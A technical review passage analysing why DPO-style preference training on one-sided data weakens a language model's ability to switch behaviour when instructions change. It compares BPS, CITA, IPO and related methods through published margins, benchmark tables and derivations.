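Wang and colleagues don't calculate the common part, c, or the instruction-dependent part, t, but both follow from their mean margins. t is half the sum of the original-side and reversed-side margins, and c is half their difference. On the Gemini pairs, the forward-only model has a t of about 0.10 and a c of 0.44, while the BPS model has a t of about 0.15 and a c of 0.14.

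The reversed-side margin was 0.360 higher with BPS, and about five-sixths of that increase came from a smaller common part, c. The BPS model's common part was still almost as large as its instruction-dependent part, so its average reversed-side margin was barely above zero.

Implicit rewards all start at zero, so these values measure what training changed. The forward-only model became slightly more sensitive to the prompt (its t rose from 0 to 0.10), but its general preference for corrected responses grew more than four times as much. As in the invented run 1, the model became more sensitive to the instruction and still got worse at switching.

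### Extra pairs, mechanical reversals and shuffled prompts

BPS adds 282 pairs, so the researchers checked whether any 282 extra pairs would help. In one control, they duplicated 282 forward pairs. In another, they added 282 reversed pairs but made the new prompts mechanically, by changing the broken constraints in each original prompt. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach, for example changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words".

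The table gives the results on the Gemini pairs. The values of c and t are again calculations from the published margins.

| Training | Original-side accuracy | Reversed-side accuracy | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Extra forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| BPS | 100.0% | 62.3% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

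Extra forward pairs didn't change accuracy. Mechanical reversals lowered c as much as BPS did, but they didn't raise t. They weakened the model's general preference for corrected responses without teaching it much about when each response is right. On the Kimi pairs, too, t was lower with mechanical reversals (0.21) than with forward pairs only (0.24), while BPS raised it to 0.33.

This comparison may make BPS look better than it is, because the same procedure produced the new prompts in its training data and in the test. A model could learn to prefer the near miss whenever a prompt is written in this style, without working out what the prompt means. The Kimi results make this less likely, since a different model wrote those prompts, but Kimi was given the same task as Gemini.

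A third control could have tested this possibility. The researchers kept the reversed pairs but shuffled the new prompts among them, so each pair had a prompt written for a different response. After this training, a model could do well on crossed pairs only by relying on the prompt's style rather than its content. The researchers report benchmark scores and a reward margin for the shuffled version, but not its reversed-side accuracy.

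### Is the margin or the data to blame?

The controls suggest that one-sided data caused the problem. Adding forward pairs did not change it, while adding reversed pairs reduced it. A smaller margin also did not reliably mean better switching. On the Gemini pairs, the model with mechanical reversals had a smaller original-side margin than the BPS model (0.213 versus 0.292), but its reversed-side accuracy was only about half as high. The same was true on the Kimi pairs, where the margins were 0.485 and 0.667. If a large margin were the main obstacle to reversing a preference, the model with mechanical reversals should have done better than the BPS model on both sets.

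A large margin could still add to the damage. The forward-only model had both the largest margin and the most one-sided data, and no experiment limited its margin while keeping the data the same. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that greater training pressure leads to a greater loss of steerability, the ability to adapt to perspectives described in the prompt. More pressure usually means both a larger margin and a closer fit to the training data, so either could explain this finding.

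Evidence from another team also points to the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied preference pairs in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller model always wrote the rejected one. Differences in the two models' styles then predict the label throughout the dataset. If a share p₁ of the larger model's responses has some feature and a share p₂ of the smaller model's does, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

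1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent, checking for bold text alone identifies the model correctly 75 per cent of the time. In one of the real datasets, a classifier that used only 11 style features perfectly separated the two models' answers to mathematics questions.

DPO on these two-model pairs produced larger margins and much higher preference accuracy during training than DPO on responses from many models ranked by a judge. But the resulting models were worse. Training on the judged data raised the IFEval score of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, by 7.8 percentage points, while training on the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.3 points on average.

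The researchers then drew responses from nine models without using a judge, so that no one style was always preferred. IFEval scores rose for all four models they trained. Qwen1.5-4B scored 9.1 points higher than the untrained model, whereas two-model data had left its score almost unchanged. Curci and colleagues did not test crossed pairs, so their results concern following instructions in general. The results show that one-sided data can raise the margin and accuracy without making the model better at following instructions.

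### Results on ordinary benchmarks

The BPS model also did better than the forward-only model on most benchmarks. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages. In the table, the IFBench and IFEval scores are averages of four measures, and the last row gives the reward margin for whole responses after 100 steps.

| Measure | Untrained | Forward only | Shuffled prompts | Mechanical reversals | BPS |
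|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Reward margin | – | 10.71 | 6.71 | 2.81 | 4.33 |

Forward-only training raised scores on the first turn of Multi-IF but lowered them on later turns. By the third turn, the forward-only model scored below the untrained model in all eight languages. BPS raised scores on every turn, and its lead over forward-only training grew from 0.7 points on the first turn to 4.3 on the third.

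Much of this lead doesn't depend on matching each response to the right prompt. Shuffled prompts recovered half of the third-turn difference between the forward-only and BPS models, and mechanical reversals recovered nearly three-quarters. Just using the near misses as the chosen responses some of the time seems to preserve performance on later turns, perhaps because it keeps the common part from growing so large. Of these methods, only BPS also improved on IFBench.

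Multi-IF also doesn't test switching directly. Its later turns are harder for several reasons, including the length of the conversation. The forward-only model's answers on IFBench averaged 5,920 tokens, compared with 1,584 for the untrained model and 2,565 for BPS, and many of its answers probably came close to the 8,192-token limit. If the model also wrote too much in Multi-IF, its long earlier answers could have made later instructions harder to follow.

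Forward-only training widened the margin mainly by making rejected responses less likely. By step 100, the chosen responses had also become less likely than before training, so this was a case of likelihood displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a version of DPO with an extra term to preserve the chosen responses. At least 96 per cent of the margin's growth came from suppressing rejected ones. A study of agents that use software tools, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), compared 16 DPO settings and found that the reward of the chosen response was a better guide to a good model than the margin or accuracy.

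Adding more reversed pairs did not always improve results. The researchers varied the number of reversed pairs per forward pair and measured performance on instruction following and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Reversed pairs per forward pair | IFBench | Multi-IF | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4 | 76.4 | 45.4 |
| 0.10 | 35.3 | 78.6 | 46.5 |
| 0.195 | 35.5 | 79.2 | 48.5 |
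| 0.30 | 32.8 | 78.4 | 47.3 |

Raising the ratio of reversed pairs from 0 to 0.10 produced most of the gain on Multi-IF. At 0.30, the IFBench score fell below that of forward-only training. The ratio of 0.195 came from keeping every reversed pair that passed validation, so the researchers did not choose it to maximise these scores.

Some results favour the forward-only model. After 60 steps, it scored 36.2 on IFBench, higher than BPS at step 100. Stopping early barely changed its overall Multi-IF score, which was 76.6 at step 60 and 76.4 at step 100. On the strictest count of individual instructions followed, the forward-only model was slightly ahead on IFBench at step 100, and also on IFEval when the researchers averaged three seeds. Across those seeds, BPS led on IFEval overall by an average of 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 in the main run. The Multi-IF and IFBench results may be similarly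 sensitive to the seed.

### Using tools

Forward-only training also made the model worse at using software tools, and BPS mostly restored this ability. On the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the untrained and BPS models completed 36 per cent of tasks and the forward-only model completed 30 per cent. On ToolBench, which tests whether a model calls the right tools, the untrained and BPS models chose the exact action 35.5 per cent of the time and the forward-only model did so 33.1 per cent of the time.

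The researchers then repeated the procedure with tool-use data. A near miss called the right function with a wrong value, and the new prompt made that value correct. They used 342 forward pairs and 51 reversed ones. Forward-only training did far less damage than before, leaving reversed-side accuracy at 75.9 per cent. BPS raised it to 82.4 per cent.

One-sided training therefore does not always make a model lose the reversed preference. A likely reason is that a tool call contains specific details that the model can compare with the request. Whether a call to book a flight to Paris is right depends on what the user asked for, so a general preference for one destination helps the model less. The better results on near misses that had answered a different question fit this explanation.

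The benchmark results for this version were mixed. BPS beat forward-only training on τ-bench overall, 47.9 per cent to 40.0, but the untrained model scored higher than both, at 49.7. On the retail part of the newer τ²-bench, forward-only training beat BPS, 43.8 per cent to 39.3. The untrained model scored 32.1 per cent on that part in this comparison but 43.8 in the main one, so even sizeable differences on this test may be unreliable.

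### From scores to written answers

An implicit reward measures only how much training changed a response's probability, so a model may still give the near miss a higher probability than the correct response after training has narrowed the gap. The 6.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the forward-only model would write the wrong response 93 per cent of the time.

The 6.8 per cent does mean that training moved nearly all the pairs in the wrong direction on the reversed side. Training with BPS moved 62 per cent of them in the right direction, usually by a small amount. BPS didn't fully learn the reversed preferences in its training data either, reaching 75.9 per cent accuracy there.

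Implicit rewards and probabilities can differ greatly in practice. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared the probabilities that trained models gave to chosen and rejected responses. Several widely used models gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs on common preference datasets. The researchers also found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two responses. A full test of switching would therefore need to measure the probabilities or, better, the answers the models write under each prompt.

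The tool-use experiment included such a test. The forward-only model produced exactly the right call under the new prompt 72.1 per cent of the time, and the BPS model 76.8 per cent. The share of crossed cases in which the model got both prompts right rose from 44.3 to 48.9 per cent. This is direct evidence that training on reversed pairs can help a model change what it writes when the prompt changes, but the improvement was much smaller than that in scores on the main crossed pairs. Wang and colleagues did not report a matching test for format instructions, where the scores had changed most.

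One team produced all these results and designed both the method and the crossed-pair test. The main model has 4 billion parameters. The team also trained two other models, with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and BPS beat forward-only training on IFBench by 1.4 to 4.1 points. However, both models came from the same Qwen family, and the team gives no crossed-pair results for them.

### Assistants trained to say more

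*Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (Han, 2026) is a behavioural study of a similar problem with length. Han trained three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 240 user messages. The target answers were direct in one version, minimal in another, and fuller in the third to avoid saying too little. Han used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate target answers, so there were no preference pairs and no reward margin.

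On 50 new Chinese requests with an instruction to stay within what the user had asked, the direct version averaged 22 characters, the minimal version 27 and the fuller version 40. When the instruction was to add no unrequested help, the difference between the direct and fuller versions was too small to be clear. A larger model with 7 billion parameters gave a stronger result. After Han supplied a sufficient answer, the direct version stopped immediately in 49 of 100 cases, the minimal version in 71 and the fuller version in 3.

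The difference may lie mainly in how much each version writes by default. In another test of the smaller models, Han asked for either a minimal answer or a broader one.

| Training answers | Length when asked for less | Length when asked for more |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 26 | 23 |
| Fuller | 87 | 75 |
| Minimal | 28 | 35 |

The fuller version wrote far more than the direct version under both instructions, and it wrote slightly more when asked for less. The direct version also failed to adjust its length in the right direction. It looked better at giving short answers because it gave them under both instructions. In terms of c and t, training on fuller answers clearly raised the common part, but this test gives little sign that it reduced a working ability to switch.

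As a remedy, Han gave the fuller version further preference-style training towards minimal answers. On a smaller set of 12 cases, its answers then averaged 13 characters under the instruction to stay within the request, but also only 12 when the prompt set no limit, so the training had replaced a long default with a short one. Han also notes that the fuller version learned from longer target answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to avoid short answers from that of copying the target answers' length.

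### Training on one objective and testing another

If large margins did harm by themselves, preferences left out of the training data should weaken most where the margin is largest. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, using pairs of objectives from four datasets. After each stage, they compared the model with the original on both objectives. An accuracy of 50 per cent means that training moved as many preference pairs in the right direction as in the wrong one.

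The table shows the results after the first stage, before the model had trained on the other objective.

| Dataset | Trained objective | Margin | Accuracy | Accuracy on the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.9 | 67.0% | 38.1% (helpfulness) |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.7 | 66.1% | 41.1% (harmlessness) |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.0 | 86.1% | 51.2% (coherence) |
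| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.9 | 66.0% | 45.3% (verbosity) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.1 | 95.6% | 51.4% (helpfulness) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.6 | 67.3% | 73.5% (harmlessness) |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.2 | 85.1% | 84.3% (honesty) |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.3 | 82.4% | 85.8% (instruction following) |

Training for harmlessness on HH-RLHF did the clearest harm, moving most helpfulness pairs in the wrong direction, even though its margin was among the smallest, at below 1. On UltraFeedback, margins of 5 and 8 came with large improvements in the other objective, probably because both objectives reward careful answers. Because these comparisons are between datasets, they cannot show how a larger margin would affect training on a single dataset. But they are strong evidence against using one margin as the danger threshold for all training data.

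The second stage had equally varied effects. On HH-RLHF, when helpfulness came first, later training for harmlessness lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent. The pairs that the model had originally favoured most strongly lost the most, whereas on UltraFeedback such pairs gained the most. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training for harmlessness lowered helpfulness accuracy from 67.3 to 57.4 per cent but doubled the average helpfulness margin from 0.6 to 1.2, so a developer tracking only the margin would have mistaken the loss for an improvement.

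The two objectives in HH-RLHF use almost entirely different prompts, and the researchers found no pair of responses with opposite labels, so these are not crossed pairs. A drop in helpfulness accuracy therefore shows that learning carried over to other prompts, but it does not show that the model failed to respond to a changed instruction.

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether training on the second objective directly opposed training on the first. They compared the directions in which each objective would change the model's trainable parameters and found them almost at right angles in all eight runs. In the simplified formula for a single training step, updates at right angles leave the other preference unchanged. Yet several preferences got worse over a whole stage, which the researchers suggest may be due to gradual drift or the absence of the earlier data. They took measurements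 at only a few points in the second stage, so their results don't explain how training on harmlessness alone had already reduced helpfulness in the first.

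## An experiment in which a larger margin came with better switching on some tests

In January 2026, Wanaskar and colleagues reported results that seem to conflict with those from one-sided DPO training. Their method, CITA (Contrastive Instruction-Tuned Alignment), gave a model a larger reward margin than DPO did on the same dataset, and the model also did better on some tests of switching. They credit a KL anchor, which they argue lets a model separate good and bad responses sharply without settling into a single way of behaving. The results count against a simple rule that larger margins make switching worse, but they are weaker evidence for the anchor because several things differed between the CITA and DPO runs.

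### Training with an instruction in every example

Each CITA training example has four parts: an instruction, a request, a chosen response and a rejected response. The loss for an example is

−log σ( m ) + λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where m is the margin between the two responses when the prompt contains both the instruction and the request. The paper's main formula leaves the reference model out of m, but its appendix explains that the code uses the ordinary DPO loss. The researchers also tried adding a term that rewarded imitation of the chosen response. It cut the margin from 2.95 to 0.10 and accuracy from 83 to 51 per cent, so they dropped it.

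The training data were about 11,000 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, and in each pair a safe response was chosen over an unsafe one. The instruction named the kinds of harm that the request might involve and asked for a safe and helpful answer. The data contained no crossed pairs, because no instruction made the unsafe response the right one. No instruction asked for a brief answer or a confident one either. Wanaskar and colleagues therefore never trained the model on opposed preferences, though they are right that a model can't satisfy such preferences while ignoring the instruction.

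They began with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and fine-tuned it to imitate the safe responses. They then trained copies of the result with three existing methods:

- DPO learned from the preference pairs.
- PPO learned from the model's own answers, which a separate reward model scored.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) had the model write six answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Simple rules gave points for refusing harmful requests, for substance and for good formatting.

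CITA started from the finished DPO model instead. For every method, the researchers trained one version with instructions in the prompts and one without.

### Margins on different scales

The paper reports margins only for DPO and CITA. It describes their training accuracy as similar, at about 89 per cent, but its detailed results show DPO two to three points higher. The fourth column divides each margin by β, which gives the average change in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one.

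| Model | Margin | β | Margin ÷ β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITA with instructions | 7.5 | 0.107 | 70 | 89.0% |
| CITA without instructions | 7.2 | 0.119 | 60 | 89.3% |
| DPO with instructions | about 6.0 | 0.1 | 60 | 91.9% |
| DPO without instructions | about 6.0 | 0.1 | 60 | 91.6% |

The CITA version without instructions has a larger margin than its DPO counterpart entirely because its β is larger. Its log odds moved about as far as DPO's. For the versions with instructions, CITA's lead over DPO is 25 per cent when measured by margin, but about 17 per cent when measured by the change in log odds.

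However, the two methods also measure change from different reference models. DPO uses the model fine-tuned on safe responses, while CITA uses the DPO model. If the averages hold for the same pairs, the log odds for the CITA model with instructions moved by about 60 during DPO and a further 70 during CITA. The total of 130 is about twice the DPO model's change from the same starting point.

This extra training makes it hard to attribute the results to CITA's loss. CITA took 120 minutes of training on top of DPO's 103, and no comparison model received a second round of ordinary DPO. The researchers also tuned CITA with an automatic search that favoured a large margin, high accuracy and low loss, but chose DPO's settings by hand. DPO might have reached a larger margin with the same search.

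### Results test by test

The table shows the scores of the four models trained with instructions. Higher is better on every test.

| Test | DPO | PPO | GRPO | CITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPTICA (fidelity × shift) | 0.389 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| TruthfulQA (difference in expressed uncertainty) | −0.005 | −0.009 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Conditional safety (difference in refusal rates) | 0.489 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
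| Length control (ratio of average lengths) | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| AQI (out of 100) | 11.8 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 55.0 |

CITA scored highest on TruthfulQA, length control and AQI, and DPO scored highest on ECLIPTICA and conditional safety. Most of the differences between them are too small to interpret. On TruthfulQA they differ by 0.018, with 95 per cent intervals of ±0.19 for CITA and ±0.15 for DPO. On length control they differ by 0.02, with intervals of ±0.73 and ±0.61. Only the difference on conditional safety, 0.089 with intervals of ±0.03, clearly exceeds the uncertainty. The paper gives no intervals for ECLIPTICA or AQI.

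CITA's lead on length control also means little in practice. The target is for longer answers to be more than four times as long as shorter ones, but CITA's were only 14 per cent longer. Wanaskar and colleagues acknowledge that every model failed this test and that the training data contained no preferences about length.

The Alignment Quality Index (AQI) measures how neatly a model's responses fall into separate clusters for values such as civility, empathy and justice. It doesn't test switching, because each of its 2,800 prompts comes with the same general instruction to be safe and helpful. CITA's large lead on AQI may reflect a real change in the model, but it can't show that the model responds to a changed instruction.

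The CITA model started as the DPO model, so the table also shows results before and after a second round of preference training. That round roughly doubled the separation between chosen and rejected responses. The ECLIPTICA score fell slightly, from 0.389 to 0.367, and the difference in refusal rates fell from 49 to 40 percentage points. The other two switching scores barely changed. If a wide separation by itself made switching fail, we would expect much larger losses, although the fall on conditional safety is compatible with some harm.

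### Models that received no instructions

The versions trained without instructions suggest that a model can have a large margin and hardly switch. CITA trained without instructions had a margin of 7.2, but its refusal rates differed by only 0.009 and its length ratio was 0.98.

However, the researchers never gave these versions the instructions during testing. On the safety test, a model trained with instructions received the strict instruction in one condition and the permissive one in the other. A model trained without them received only the request both times. Its input was identical in the two conditions, so any difference between its answers came from random sampling. These scores therefore don't measure how the margin affects switching.

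The flaw also affects the paper's main measure, instruction sensitivity, which is the score of the version given instructions minus the score of the version without them. Wanaskar and colleagues say this isolates the causal effect of the instructions, but a model that had always been able to follow instructions would also show a gain, because only one version was given them.

On TruthfulQA, CITA gained 0.054 and DPO gained 0.001, which the paper presents as 54 times stronger adaptation. Most of the gap comes from the versions without instructions, which scored −0.040 for CITA and −0.006 for DPO. Both should score zero on average because their inputs never changed. The paper attributes CITA's negative score to poor calibration inherited from DPO, but chance could explain it, since the interval is ±0.12.

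A fair comparison would give the same test instructions to all the models, including the one fine-tuned only on safe responses. The researchers trained that model with and without instructions but left it out of their results, so we can't tell whether preference training improved or weakened the switching it could already do. An appendix lists an ECLIPTICA score of 0.25 for "DPO + prompting", but the researchers don't specify which DPO model they used. The appendix also lists 0.12 for prompting without examples. Models that saw no instructions at all scored higher, at 0.20 to 0.24, so the appendix figures probably come from a different setup.

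### How 86.7 per cent is calculated

The paper's headline result is an "instruction-alignment efficiency" of 86.7 per cent for CITA, 56.1 for DPO, 36.1 for GRPO and 20.4 for PPO. Each figure is the average of a method's normalised gains on the five tests, not the share of instructions the model followed. The paper doesn't give the formula for normalising the gains, but one calculation reproduces all four figures to within rounding. On each test, the method with the smallest gain gets 10 per cent, the method with the largest gets 100, and the others fall in proportion between them.

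| Test | DPO gain | CITA gain | DPO scaled | CITA scaled | Effect on CITA's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPTICA | 0.172 | 0.162 | 100% | 74% | −5 points |
| TruthfulQA | 0.001 | 0.054 | 10% | 100% | +18 points |
| Conditional safety | 0.475 | 0.391 | 100% | 58% | −8 points |
| Length control | 0.130 | 0.164 | 61% | 100% | +8 points |
| AQI | −6.2 | 26.4 | 10% | 100% | +18 points |

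This scaling turns small differences into large ones. CITA gets 100 per cent for length control even though its ratio of 1.14 is far below the target of 4. TruthfulQA adds 18 points to CITA's lead from a difference that could easily be due to chance. AQI adds another 18, although it doesn't test a change of instruction. The paper's AQI results are also inconsistent, since an appendix gives DPO's gain as +22.4 instead of −6.2.

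Without AQI, CITA's lead would fall from about 31 points to 15. Without both AQI and TruthfulQA, DPO would lead by 87 per cent to 77 per cent. The headline result therefore can't establish that CITA switches better than DPO.

### The argument for the KL anchor

Wanaskar and colleagues argue that the most common instructions in the data have the most influence on the shared parameters, and that if nothing limits this influence, their margins can grow until one way of responding dominates. They see two safeguards against this in CITA. Each pair's training effect weakens as its margin grows, as it does in DPO, and the anchor applies under every instruction in the data.

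For a small change in the parameters, δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ,

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly each parameter change alters the model's output probabilities. If g is the gradient of the preference loss, the best small step is

δ = −(1/λ) F⁻¹ g.

The anchor therefore shrinks every step, most strongly in directions that would change the outputs a lot. If the reference model already switches well, staying near it should help preserve that ability. But the anchor acts only on the training prompts, which all ask for safe answers, so it would protect switching on instructions about length or confidence only if its effect carried over from those prompts.

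The formula that the appendix gives for the code is not a KL divergence, though. It is

½ · ( average log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) + average log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

This formula averages over fixed responses from the dataset instead of the trained model's own responses, so it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. If the log probabilities of both responses fell by 20, the term would also fall by 20 and lower the loss, even though the model had moved away from its reference.

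If the code matches this formula, the term encourages one kind of drift instead of preventing drift. With λ = 0.000235, the weight the researchers used, its downward push on the chosen response is at first only about 1/450 as strong as the upward push from the preference loss. But the upward push weakens as the margin grows, and past a margin of about 6.8 the downward push is stronger. That could add to likelihood displacement, but the paper doesn't report the log probabilities needed to check this.

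The researchers tested what happens without the term by training CITA with different values of λ and measuring the margin and the ECLIPTICA score.

| λ | Margin | ECLIPTICA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.00005 | 5.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.00023 | 7.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.0005 | 6.8 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 5.5 | 0.29 |

Switching was worst without the anchor term, as predicted. But the margin was also smallest without it, which contradicts the paper's explanation that the anchor stops margins from growing unchecked. Across the six settings, a larger margin always came with a higher ECLIPTICA score. This is the paper's most direct evidence against the idea that larger margins make switching worse, because the method and dataset stayed the same.

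This is still weak evidence. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each version. Two of the paper's tables also give different results for λ = 0.0005. This one gives a margin of 6.8 and a score of 0.34, while the other gives 7.5 and 0.37. It is also hard to see why such a small term would double the margin. With λ at 0, CITA is just more DPO training, yet it scores 0.22, far below the 0.389 of the DPO model it started from.

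Other results in the paper suggest that a model can switch without an explicit anchor. GRPO used neither a reference model nor a KL penalty, but scored higher than CITA on ECLIPTICA (0.385 against 0.367) and almost the same on TruthfulQA. DPO had no separate KL term and scored highest on ECLIPTICA and conditional safety.

DPO constrains the model implicitly through its reference model. According to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), this constraint can weaken the training signal on pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem as a target margin that can be negative. For switching, this would matter most where the reference model doesn't already reverse its preference and the trained model has to learn to.

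Wanaskar and colleagues attribute the whole 30.6-point gap between CITA and DPO to the difference between explicit and implicit KL control. The experiment can't support this, because CITA also had a different starting point, more training and more thorough tuning. *Swiss Knife*, a later project plan from the same laboratory, Pragya Lab, makes the more modest claim that the behaviours CITA teaches still interfere with one another and that the KL term only partly prevents this.

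### When raising β raises the margin

The researchers also varied β, and here a larger margin often came with worse switching. The fourth column is again calculated from the published figures.

| β | Accuracy | Margin | Margin ÷ β | ECLIPTICA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% | 4.2 | 84 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 89% | 7.5 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 0.15 | 91% | 8.1 | 54 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 92% | 9.2 | 46 | 0.31 |

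When β increased from 0.10 to 0.20, the margin rose from 7.5 to 9.2 and accuracy rose by three points, but the ECLIPTICA score fell from 0.37 to 0.31. Wanaskar and colleagues conclude that separating preferences too sharply makes a model less responsive to changed instructions.

But the model with the largest margin, trained at β = 0.20, had separated the responses least. Its log odds had moved by 46, compared with 75 at β = 0.10. Its margin was larger only because the margin is this movement multiplied by β. If wide separation made models rigid, this model should have been the least rigid of the four.

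Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains how the two numbers can move in opposite directions. In DPO, β affects the size of each training step as well as the scale of the rewards. Let Δ be the change in a pair's log odds from the reference model, so that the margin is βΔ. The push on the pair has strength β · σ(−βΔ). Suppose training effectively stops when this falls below some small value τ. Then, as long as β is more than twice τ,

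Δ = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

βΔ = log( β/τ − 1 ).

As β increases, the margin βΔ keeps growing, but slowly. The movement Δ grows at first, peaks when β is about 4.6 times τ, and then shrinks. The model hardly changes if β is less than twice τ, because the initial push is too weak.

Kruzhilov found this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3. The model ended up further from its reference at β = 0.002 (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token) than at β = 0.01 (0.54). Those runs used plain gradient descent. CITA used AdamW, which adjusts its step sizes and partly masks the effect, so the peak would be at a different β. The CITA figures move in the directions that the formulas predict beyond the peak.

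The drop in switching at high β therefore needs another explanation. The larger β may have changed which pairs the model learned most from. The drop may also be noise, since the paper gives only one score per setting and no confidence intervals.

If their scores are reliable, the two sets of runs show no consistent relationship between margin and switching. Larger margins came with better switching when λ varied, but with worse switching when β rose above 0.10. Neither result shows that the margin was the cause. All the experiments used one model, one preference dataset and English prompts. The researchers measured the margin only on pairs where the instruction called for the safe response, so they can't tell how much of it depended on the instruction and how much was a general preference for safe answers.

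## Other training methods that tie preference to the instruction

If one-sided data are the main cause of poor switching, limiting the margin should help little. Adding opposed preferences to the data, or giving the scorer the applicable preference as an input, should help more. Researchers have built methods of each kind, usually for other purposes, and few have tested them on crossed pairs.

### Giving the margin a finite target

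Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023. They started from a general goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

average of Ψ( P(y beats y′ | x) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where P is the chance that a labeller prefers y to y′, and Ψ is a function that the developer chooses. Setting Ψ to the log odds, log( P / (1 − P) ), gives the goal behind DPO. The log odds are infinite when every labeller agrees, so the KL penalty cannot hold the policy back, whatever the value of β. IPO uses P itself, which never exceeds 1.

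Let h be the change in the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, measured from the reference model. IPO counts each labelled pair in both orders. In the order "chosen, rejected" the target for h is 1/β, and in the opposite order the target is 0. The average squared error is

½ (h − 1/β)² + ½ (−h)² = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

Since the margin m is βh, multiplying by β² turns this into the loss that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives:

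(m − ½)².

The loss is lowest at a margin of ½ and rises on either side. When β is 0.1, a margin of ½ means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response by e⁵, or about 148. If only 80 of 100 labels favour that response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.3.

On one-sided data, though, the margin is c + t, the common part plus the instruction-dependent part. IPO's loss is then (c + t − ½)², whose gradient is the same for both parts and reaches zero when c + t = ½. Suppose training adds four units of c for every unit of t, roughly the ratio in the forward-only run by Wang and colleagues. IPO would stop at c = 0.4 and t = 0.1, with a reversed-side margin of −0.3. A target ten times smaller would shrink that margin to −0.03, which still has the wrong sign.

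A cap could still protect the model's output. Suppose the reference model's log odds favour the right response by 4 under the reversed instruction. With β at 0.1, a reversed-side margin of −0.3 lowers this lead by 3, so the right response stays ahead. An uncapped run with a margin three times as large would lower it by 9, putting the wrong response ahead. In this case the smaller margin would do less harm, even though the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly in both runs.

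If the data contain both sides of a crossed pair, IPO's total loss is

(t + c − ½)² + (t − c − ½)² = 2(t − ½)² + 2c²,

which is lowest when c is 0 and t is ½. The reversed data, rather than the cap, remove the common part.

There seems to be no published test of IPO under changed instructions. The same survey reports a synthetic experiment with a fixed set of options, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), later extensions train on fresh preference data, combine helpfulness with safety, or add constraints.

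### A reward model that reads examples

The closest test of a capped margin uses an explicit reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a model that reads several labelled preference pairs before it scores a new one. The labelled pairs show which kind of response the user prefers, so they serve the same purpose as an instruction.

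The model gives each response two numbers, one for its quality and one for the strength of the evidence. From these it forms a probability distribution over how likely the user is to prefer the first response. A penalty with weight λ pulls this distribution towards a uniform one, in which every probability is equally plausible. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss on a pair then has a single finite optimum. From their formula, the best gap between the two quality scores is

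log( 1 + 1/λ ).

With λ at 0.1, the best gap is about 2.4, equivalent to a 92 per cent chance of preferring the chosen response. Without the penalty, it is infinite, as in ordinary reward modelling.

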